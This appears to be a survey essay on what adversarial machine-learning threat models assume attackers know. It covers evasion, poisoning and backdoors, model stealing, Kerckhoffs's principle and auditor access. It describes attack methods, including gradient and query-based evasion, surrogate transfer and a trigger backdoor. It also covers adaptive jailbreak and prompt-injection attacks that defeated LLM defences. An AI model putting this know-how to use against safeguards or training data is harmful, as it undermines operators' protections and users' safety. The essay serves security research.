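# What attackers on machine learning systems are assumed to know: training data, training code, settings and computing power

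## Attacks, threat models and what the white-box and black-box labels leave out

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker may want to get a particular message past a spam filter, make a face-recognition system accept the wrong face, or find out whose records were used to train a medical model. Researchers who test a system against such attacks must first decide what the attacker has. They have long summarised this in one word, calling an attacker who holds the model "white-box" and one who can only send it inputs and see the outputs "black-box". Both labels describe access to the finished model, but not whether the attacker also has the training data, the code, knowledge of the defence or a lot of computing power.

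### How a model comes about, and how people attack it

Take a classifier that tells cats from dogs, the example with which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, introduce training. Its makers collect $n$ photographs $x_i$ and give each a label $y_i$. The classifier is a function $h_\theta(x)$. Its makers fix its architecture (the number, kind and arrangement of its layers) in advance; its parameters $\theta$, also called weights, start out random. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an answer lies from the label, and training adjusts $\theta$ step by step to bring down the average loss:

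$$\hat r(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the general form of supervised learning. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a kind of survey. The training procedure consists of the code and settings that adjust $\theta$: the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate, any random cropping or flipping of the photographs, and the number of passes over the data. After training, $\theta$ stays fixed and the model computes $h_\theta(x)$ for new photographs.

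A model's parameters are determined by the training data, the training procedure and some random numbers. Anyone who has the data and the procedure can run the training again. The second model will have different parameters because it started from a different random point, but it will usually behave much like the first.

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks for state workforce agencies in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. Research on evasion mostly studies adversarial examples, which are images with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

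Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data. For example, an attacker might add photographs of dogs with a small yellow square in the corner, all labelled "cat". The trained model would then classify ordinary photographs correctly but label any dog with a yellow square a cat. Poisoning that plants a hidden trigger like this is called a backdoor, while cruder poisoning only makes the model perform worse.

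In model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker sends many photographs to a paid service, keeps the answers and trains a rival model on them. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. If a clinic for one disease trained a model on its patients' records, showing that a person's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis. Attackers often infer membership with shadow models, which they train on known data to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and other records.

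The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences, define this rate for a backdoor as the number of activations divided by the number of inputs carrying the trigger. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of adversarial examples, object that the score overstates the success of attacks on inaccurate models. The ImageNet classifiers in one of their comparisons misclassified about a quarter of ordinary images, and counting those images as successes credits an evasion attack with errors it didn't cause. One remedy is to count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

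### Reading the training data and altering it

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, under which an attack or a defence is tested. Grosse and colleagues define knowledge as what the attacker knows or has access to, and capability as what the attacker can alter. They also count feeding the model inputs and observing its outputs as a capability. NIST does the same, and its list of capabilities also includes control over training data, labels, source code, the model itself and the inputs at the time of use.

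Read access and write access to training data allow different attacks. With read access, as Papernot and colleagues put it, an adversary can mimic the model; with write access, the adversary can corrupt it. Neither kind of access implies the other. If a company trains on a public image collection, anyone can download the pictures, but nobody outside can change the company's stored copy. A person who posts doctored photographs on a website that the company scrapes, however, alters the training set without seeing the rest of it. Protecting the data against tampering blocks one route to poisoning but does nothing to prevent imitation. The phrase "no access to the training data" in a threat model is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies read or write access.

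### White-box, black-box and grey-box

The labels are clearest when they refer only to the model. A white-box attacker then has the architecture and the parameters, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the architecture without the parameters. Under these definitions, a white-box or black-box attacker may or may not have the training data.

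The labels are used inconsistently. NIST's general definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data and hyperparameters, but its chapter on evasion mentions only architecture and parameters. Abad and colleagues require knowledge of the training algorithm, hyperparameters and data as well as the weights, and define grey-box as "anything" that is neither white-box nor black-box. Papernot and colleagues require only "some information" about the model or its training data, which would make many black-box attackers white-box. Yet their table of attacks has a black-box row for adversaries with access to the training data.

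"Black-box" is the looser of the two. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) it rules out access to the model, the code and the datasets alike. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risk, has entries for black-box attacks "using training data". Much of the black-box literature also lets the attacker know the architecture, as *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) observes. An attacker with queries, the fine-tuning procedure, the size of the dataset and similar data of their own counts as grey-box in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025). The oddest case is probably *ME-Net* (2019), whose authors handed an attacker the architecture and the weights and still called the attack black-box, because the attacker did not know about a preprocessing step in front of the network.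 (They do mention that others would say grey-box.)

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used "black-box" loosely in *MNIST challenge*, a public contest to attack a classifier of handwritten digits. They withheld the weights and the random seed but released the architecture and the training code. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and write that assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and capabilities "can vary wildly".

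### Two black-box attackers and one classifier

A single target makes it easiest to see how much this matters. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They defended it by adversarial training, in which they attacked the current network at each training step and then trained it on the attacked images. The network classifies 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. An attacker may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

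An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, which way to nudge each pixel to make the network's error grow. The attack takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, pulls the image back into the permitted range $x+\mathcal S$, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

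This is projected gradient descent (PGD). With twenty steps, it reduces the accuracy to 45.8%. The formula contains $\theta$, so a black-box attacker cannot use it directly on the target and needs an indirect method.

An attacker can also query the target network directly. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, attacked the network that Mądry's laboratory had released, using only the loss it returned for each query. They had noticed that PGD mostly ends up pushing pixels to the edge of the permitted range, so they reduced the problem to choosing plus 8 or minus 8 for each pixel, which requires no gradient. Their attack first makes this choice for blocks of four by four pixels, keeps the changes that raise the loss, then splits the blocks and repeats the process. On 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly,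 with a budget of 20,000 queries per image, it succeeded 48.0% of the time and used 1,261 queries on average. The attacker had no training data or training code and did not train a model.

The other attacker sends no exploratory queries. This attacker has the training set, the training code with the defence built in, and enough hardware to run it. The hardware requirement is substantial, because adversarial training with seven attack steps for every training step needs roughly eight times the gradient computations of ordinary training. The attacker trains an independent copy of the network, runs PGD on the copy, where all the gradients are available, and submits the finished images to the target. The copy is a surrogate model, a model the attacker trains or downloads in order to build inputs for use against another. The attack works to the extent that images which fool the copy also fool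 the target, a property known as transferability. Mądry and colleagues tried this attack, under the name "black-box", and the target's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 64.2%. The attack therefore succeeded on about $(87.3-64.2)/87.3$, or 26%, of the images the network had originally classified correctly.

Attacks generated on a copy of the model with the same architecture and training data, but without adversarial training, did hardly any damage and left the original model's accuracy at 86.0%.

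| Attacker | What the attacker has | Correctly classified images flipped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's weights | 47–48% | Mądry and colleagues; Moon and colleagues |
| "Black-box", queries only | Up to 20,000 queries per image, with the loss returned | 48.0% | Moon and colleagues |
| "Black-box", near copy | Training set, training code with the defence, hardware | about 26% | Mądry and colleagues |
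| "Black-box", undefended copy | Training set, architecture, hardware | about 1.5% | Mądry and colleagues |

The attacker who knew far more did worse, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different samples of images and the copy-based attack dates from 2017. The same happened in the digit contest, where PGD against three retrained copies left the network at 93.54% accuracy. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs, later brought it down to 88.25%, about as low as the best entry on the white-box leaderboard.

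That order does not always hold. Both networks had adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues found to weaken transfer. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), attacks using surrogates trained on the targets' own training data reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers to roughly 1 to 5%, while attacks using surrogates made without that data reduced it to 45 to 59%.

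The two attackers also fail for different reasons. Limiting queries or returning labels alone hampers only the first, and keeping the training set secret hampers only the second. A developer's report that a model "resists black-box attacks" is therefore of little use unless it is clear which attacker the developer had in mind. A real attacker can also combine the two methods, as in the hybrid attacks in the survey by Suya and colleagues, which take a starting point from a surrogate and refine it with queries.

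Attackers can sometimes train a surrogate model without the target's training set. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers generated synthetic inputs, had the target label them and trained a surrogate on the labeled data. Of the adversarial examples they built using the surrogate, 84.24% fooled the target, a network run by the company MetaMind. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples built for one model often fool another with a different architecture or training set, provided both perform the same task.

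### What an attacker may have beyond the model

The labels leave four things open, all of which appeared in the example. The first is the attacker's data, which may be the training set itself or auxiliary data that resembles it. Attackers use this data for poisoning and backdoor attacks, to train surrogate models for evasion, and to train shadow models for membership inference. Auxiliary data can resemble the training set more or less closely. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for plentiful data that only partly overlaps with the target's, although they think this is the most likely situation in practice.

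Knowing the training procedure helps attackers who need to imitate training. These include attackers who build a surrogate or shadow model, and poisoners, who have to predict how training on the poisoned data will affect the model. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, so it requires knowledge of the defence. The undefended copy above shows how much less effective an evasion attack can be without that knowledge. Abad and colleagues report that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know about them.

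Computing power is strictly a capability, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum sensibly discuss it together with knowledge, because data and code are of little use to an attacker without the computing power to train a model. Surrogate, shadow-model and poisoning attacks all need it. In some of the poisoning attacks that Papernot and colleagues describe, the attacker trains a new model for every candidate poison point. Comparisons between attacks usually count iterations, but Suya and colleagues want them to take local running time into account.

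Researchers disagree about how much an evaluation should grant the attacker. Some would grant everything except a secret that the defender has declared in advance, because a system should hold against the worst case. NIST gives the same reason for studying white-box attacks. Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed 271 practitioners, say that research is "often too generous with the attacker" and should grant what real attackers can get. Fenaux and Kerschbaum would list the attacker's knowledge under model, data, training and defence, so that evaluators can test the parts separately.

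## The view that the attacker should be assumed to know everything but a declared secret

The rule that a tester should grant the attacker everything except a declared secret comes from cryptography. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that the commanders of an army could share for years. The second is that the cipher not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it at will. People now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle and state it as the rule that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows all of it but the key.

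Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material parts of a system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. He argued that when many people hold these parts, the system is at risk in every engagement that one of them joins, even if every clerk is honest. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to replace its code dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He added that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that reveal keys.

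In 1949 Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, put the principle into mathematics. He defined a secrecy system as a whole family of reversible transformations $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_m$, each with a probability. The key $i$ selects one of them, which turns the message $M$ into the cryptogram $E$:

$$E=T_iM$$

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the family of transformations and their probabilities, but not which transformation $i$ is in use. He answered the objection that codebreakers often don't know which system they face by counting this uncertainty as part of the key. This adds little to the key. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has $26!$ possible keys, or $\log_2 26!\approx 88$ bits, and not knowing which of three equally likely kinds of cipher is in use adds only $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ bits. Shannon also argued that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence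 safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

### From ciphers to learning systems

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It advises assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge of how a defence works, even when the attacker can only query the model. One reason is that researchers publish their defences, so attackers can read about them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and the source code for all thirteen was public or available on request.

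The other reason is logical. Write $A(K)$ for the set of attacks that an attacker with knowledge $K$ can carry out, and $s(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$. More knowledge never removes an attack from the set, since the attacker is free to ignore it. So if $K'$ includes everything in $K$,

$$\max_{a\in A(K)}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A(K')}s(a)$$

A defence that holds against the fully informed attacker therefore holds against every less informed one, and the tester need not guess what each attacker knows. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a result reveals about any one person's record, likewise holds against an attacker who knows all the other records. The drawback of assuming a fully informed attacker is that a defence may fail a test because of an attacker that will never appear in practice. Grosse and colleagues make this complaint based on their survey of practitioners.

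The inequality holds only if both attackers have the same capabilities, so a result for small pixel changes implies nothing about large ones, however much the attacker knew. It also concerns the best possible attack, whereas testers measure only the attacks they thought of. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat it as a warning sign when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. When this happens, the white-box attack was probably a poor one.

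### The record of adaptive attacks

Much of the support for this view comes from defences that looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) starts its summary of this history with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who in 2017 evaded all ten of the adversarial example detection methods they examined. According to a count by Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence at that time had faced an adaptive attack before publication.

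Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their attacker knew the model and the defence but not the random numbers that some defences draw for each input. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which means that the defence made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, had a claimed accuracy of 46% under attack, and the new attack reduced this to 9%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its accuracy under attack was 47%, close to the original figure.

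By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from the main conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on every one they had chosen. They broke all thirteen. In most cases the defended classifier did no better under attack than an undefended one. (ME-Net, whose authors had called an attacker with the weights "black-box", was among them.)

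All nine of the 2018 defences and all thirteen of the 2020 ones already claimed to resist a white-box attacker, so these results don't quite show what happens when attackers learn how a defence works. The designers had assumed that attackers would have this knowledge but made poor use of it in their own tests, often by rerunning an attack built for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. How well a full-knowledge threat model tests a defence therefore depends on how much effort evaluators put into exploiting that knowledge.

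The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. Others were meant for prompt injections, in which text the model reads while working, such as an email, carries instructions from an attacker. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones, and for a third the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors failed 71% of the time. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used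 to rank the defences.

One of the twelve defences, MELON, allows a direct estimate of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. Attackers with no knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time, and those with full knowledge of the paper and code succeeded 95% of the time. Knowledge therefore added 19 percentage points, but most of the success came from persistent search with feedback. Human participants also did well with limited information. In a selected set of scenarios, they collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. These results support using strong testers at least as much as they support giving testers full knowledge of the defence.

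Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker a large amount of computing power, and they cite Kerckhoffs for that as well as for knowledge of the design. The closest passage in Kerckhoffs is about how long a cipher must resist attack. Some officers held that three or four hours was enough, since orders in battle are soon out of date. He answered that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Nasr and colleagues similarly reject defences that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues disagree in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), where they say defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than seek perfect robustness.

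*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training still holds up in experiments, though it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't protect against kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, but changes that people can't see are typically larger than that. Both methods are public, and neither becomes weaker when an attacker reads about it, which is what Kerckhoffs required of a cipher.

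### What could serve as the key

Kerckhoffs could demand so much openness because a cipher's security can rest on a secret key. The key is small, which Shannon wanted because it must be sent over a channel the enemy cannot tap. It is also random and replaceable. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who quote the principle often forget the clause about replacement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* keeps that clause, requiring a defender who holds something secret to justify doing so, to be able to replace it easily, and to make sure that queries reveal nothing about it.

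A model's weights are the obvious choice for the secret, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can keep them private. But the weights are large, and replacing them means training again. Retraining also protects less than changing a cipher key, which makes a stolen key useless for future messages. Some of the inputs that fooled the old network will also fool the retrained one, as the near-copy attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues showed.

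Training data is a worse candidate for the secret. A developer cannot draw a new training set at random, and parts of it may be public or held by other people. In membership inference, the defence has to protect the data itself, so the data is more like the message than the key.

The code and settings used in training resemble Kerckhoffs's tables and devices, since whole teams work with them. Shannon's measure of information suggests that hiding them adds little security. If an attacker regards a thousand configurations as equally likely, the secret contains only about ten bits. But checking a guess about a training procedure may require training a model, whereas a codebreaker can check a guess at a short key in a moment. If each trial takes a week of computing, searching the thousand configurations could take up to a thousand weeks of computing.

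Several groups have tried to build a proper key into a classifier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) assumes that the attacker has the architecture, the training and test data and the classifier's outputs, but not a secret transformation inside the system. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) detects adversarial examples by unusual activity inside the network. The key selects the rule for what counts as unusual, and the defender responds to attacks by changing the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes networks with different keys built in, so that an adversarial example made for one fails on another. It acknowledges that it would be impractical to give every unit of a product costing a few dollars its own key. If the units share a key, however, an attacker who extracts it from one has it for all of them, as with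 the code dictionary.

Replacing the secret also takes a lot of work in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), where a key scrambles each image before it reaches the network and changing the key means retraining the model. The threat model also assumes that the attacker can't see any output the model produces with the correct key, so the defense doesn't have to ensure that queries reveal nothing about the key. A public service could hardly satisfy that assumption, because every answer to a customer would be such an output.

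Randomness that the system draws afresh for each input comes closest to a real key. It is short and random, and it replaces itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts it as a legitimate secret as long as the attacker knows the distribution. Whether it protects anything is another matter. Write $h_k$ for the classifier as it behaves under key $k$. An attacker who knows only the distribution of $k$ looks for a permitted input $x'$ that maximises

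$$\Pr_k\big[h_k(x')\neq y\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct label. If one input fools the classifier under nearly every key, the attacker has no need to learn which key is in use. Athalye and colleagues found such inputs for a defence that resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had got its accuracy down to 32.8% with their own strongest attack, and had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out and brought the accuracy to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

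Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, failed in a similar way. It hides a secret word in a test prompt and treats the input as safe if the model can still repeat the word. Nasr and colleagues didn't need the word to find inputs that passed the check and still diverted the model to another task, on which it did about as well as an undefended model. An attacker could defeat these defences without the secret, whereas reading a message protected by a good cipher is impractical without the key.

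"Everything but a declared secret" is a looser rule for learning systems than it was for ciphers, because the secret is often hard to replace and may add little protection. Athalye and colleagues accept that a developer may keep some things secret, including the weights. But they say any convincing threat model should assume that the attacker can send queries and knows at least the architecture and the training algorithm, though not necessarily the training data.

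### Giving auditors more than outsiders have

A developer can follow the rule without publishing anything, by giving the information to testers in confidence. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the case for this. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly been able only to send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues want them to have white-box access and also what they call outside-the-box access. This covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system: methods, code, documentation, hyperparameters, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. Their comparison of access levels comes to this:

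| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets; attack by hand, with inputs made on another model, or by searches that need no gradients |
| Grey-box (for example, with output probabilities) | All of the above, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box (any computation on the model, but no copying) | All of the above, plus attacks that use gradients or alter the model's internal values; study of its internal mechanisms; fine-tuning |
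| White-box | All of the above, plus copying the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Examine the methods and the data; use the source code; design tests that complement the developer's own |

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, rather than a higher level of it. Having all of a model's weights does not let an auditor examine the training data, and an auditor who has only the data and code cannot query the model.

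Part of the argument for giving auditors inside information is that it saves them time. Auditors want to try fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, because it can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed. Developers may have spent weeks or months finding the right settings for this, and an auditor who has them can start at once. Auditors who know what the developer has already tested can look elsewhere. If the people who rated a model's answers during training were unrepresentative, that suggests which biases to look for. Some problems are visible only in the data. Researchers who could inspect widely used training sets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had missed, and auditors who suspect poisoning also need to see the data. The argument holds even if outside attackers lack this information, because it helps a few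 auditors with limited time find what many attackers might find eventually.

Developers worry that auditors will leak models or trade secrets, and a leaked model could also help people who want to misuse it. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. A developer can let auditors run computations on the model remotely without copying it, or give them a mock model and mock data on which to prepare tests for the real ones. Remote access is hard to secure because some seemingly harmless outputs, such as the products of weights and internal activations, may allow an auditor to reconstruct the parameters. Auditors can also work in secure rooms at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The legal safeguards are confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest,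 as in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI developers regularly try to hire one another's researchers, who take what they know with them. This also strengthens the case for assuming that attackers know the training procedure. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also refuse access because a thorough audit might expose weaknesses that damage their reputation or make them liable.

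Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, instead propose black-box access as the minimum, adding only what a particular audit needs. Queries do not expose proprietary code and data, they cost less, and the same test works on many systems and still works after a developer changes the training pipeline. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot show whether a developer followed good practice, but they consider access to the whole pipeline often unnecessary. The two positions suit different audits. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and a standard set of queries is largely enough to check many such products against one rule. Queries are less suitable for finding out how badly a system can fail, because any finite number of them can reveal failures but cannot, without further assumptions, rule them out.

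## The view that evaluations should grant only what real attackers have

Casper and colleagues would give auditors more information than outsiders have, but other researchers think an evaluation should grant its attacker only what a real one could get. They argue this partly because defending against attackers who will never appear takes engineers' time away from the attackers already at work, and because some defences, such as adversarial training, make a product less accurate for its ordinary users. A test with a fully informed attacker can also be too hard to be useful. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, so a company can't tell from their result which ones would have stopped the attackers it faces.

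The other part concerns the attacker's budget. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers weigh costs against benefits. To put this in a formula, suppose that a success is worth $b$ to the attacker, and that method $a$ costs $c_a$ and works with probability $p_a$. An attacker who wants profit picks the method with the largest

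$$p_a\,b-c_a$$

and stays away if no method has a positive return. Take some invented figures. A success is worth 1,000 dollars, and blurring the logo on a fake bank page costs 10 dollars and works 30% of the time, for an expected profit of 290 dollars. An attack using the detector's gradients works 90% of the time but costs 800 dollars in stolen information and engineering, which leaves 100 dollars. The attacker will blur logos, while a full-knowledge evaluation will report a 90% success rate for a method that nobody uses. Extra knowledge never lowers an attacker's best possible success rate, but it may cost more than it earns.

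Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to start from these costs and benefits, which determine how likely an attack is. The defender combines likelihood and damage to assess the risk, then compares it with the price of a countermeasure. They consider research on attackers with perfect knowledge legitimate, but argue that evaluations are expensive and that companies can reasonably deal with the common threats first.

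### A survey of what outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what outsiders can access in their AI projects. Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 people who worked with AI models or data, through social media, Slack groups, LinkedIn and personal contacts. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 participants answered all of them. Each participant described one AI project and classified its training data, parameters, inputs at the time of use and outputs as "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". Participants also estimated what share of the training data came from public sources and how many outputs a third party could obtain by querying the model over its lifetime.

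The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the training data nor the parameters. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the outputs. Only 1.8% gave access to everything. These percentages are based on all participants, including the quarter who skipped at least one of the four questions.

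Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with what published attacks require. They covered six kinds of attack, including property inference, in which the attacker uses a model's weights to work out sensitive characteristics of its training data. Every one of the six was possible against some participants' systems:

| Attack | Access it needs | Participants who grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
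| Backdoor | Training data, and inputs at the time of use | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Parameters and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the parameters | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

The figures for poisoning and backdoors need careful interpretation, because the question about access didn't distinguish reading the training data from altering it. They also leave out indirect routes of attack. For example, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models made by somebody else, and an attacker could plant a backdoor in such a model before the participant downloads it.

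The complaint that research is too generous to attackers rests on two comparisons. The first concerns how much training data the attacker can alter. An earlier review covered sixteen poisoning papers, in which the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the data in thirteen and more in three. It also covered 32 backdoor papers, in which the attacker altered 10 to 30% in twenty and less in the rest. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data from public sources as a stand-in for what outsiders could alter. That share was zero for 30.3% of participants and below 10% for another 20.4%. They estimate that it was between 10 and 30% for at most 10.7%, so the range researchers studied most was the rarest in practice. However, the printed questionnaire has no answer between 15% and 25%, so this range may be more common than they estimate. On the other hand, someone who posts doctored pages on the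 web controls only a small part of the public data a company collects. Shares may also be the wrong measure for language models, where the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more.

The second comparison concerns queries:

| Queries available or needed | Participants who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
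| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Few participants set their limit at the number of queries most attacks need, and Grosse and colleagues recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works when the limit is 100,000. The last three rows add up to 24.1% of participants, who allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven evasion attacks. That total partly overstates how widely the attacks would work. The slides for a talk on the survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), give the evasion papers' figures per attacked input, whereas participants gave a total for the model's lifetime. An attacker with a lifetime limit of 1,000 queries might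 therefore be able to attack only a few inputs.

The sample leans towards Europe and covers only English speakers. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited partly among their own contacts. They excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Every project counts once, however many users it has, so the percentages describe developers' habits better than the systems attackers care about. The answers cover only the ways for attackers to gain access that practitioners know of, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater.

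The survey also doesn't show whether outsiders could learn participants' training settings or get similar data, although realistic tests of membership inference depend on both. However, 88.8% of participants said they used open-source code, so part of many training procedures is probably public.

Grosse and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot. They found no significant correlation between how much participants knew about AI security and how much access those participants gave outsiders. Access may therefore depend on business needs, and it can change with them. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on query limits because these are easy to reconfigure.

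### How known attackers behave

Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and the security company Norton, looked at attackers themselves. One of their case studies describes the four layers of defence that a spammer on Facebook has to get past. The first looks for automated activity and stops anyone who sends many queries in a short time. The second checks whether the spammer obtained the account or permission legitimately, the third looks for unusual behaviour, and the last examines the content. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are used mainly in the last layer. Spammers typically can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Someone who stole the content classifier's weights would still know little about the system as a whole.

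Another case study concerns phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to collect passwords. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues the logs of its commercial detector, which uses several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. These used altered lettering in the company's name (25 pages), blurred logos (23), cropping (20) and other tricks that phishers have used for decades. The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient. The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me were similarly simple, using masks and pictures of other people.

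The third case was a contest in 2021, in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. By the usual measure, the number of queries, the winning team's attack took the least effort. But the winners were two people who made their last submission on day 42, while the person who used 608 queries worked alone and had finished by day 12. The winners had planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leader was using. They also held back to watch the other teams, so they spent less time working than the 42 days suggest. An evaluation that counts only queries leaves out the attacker's time and expertise.

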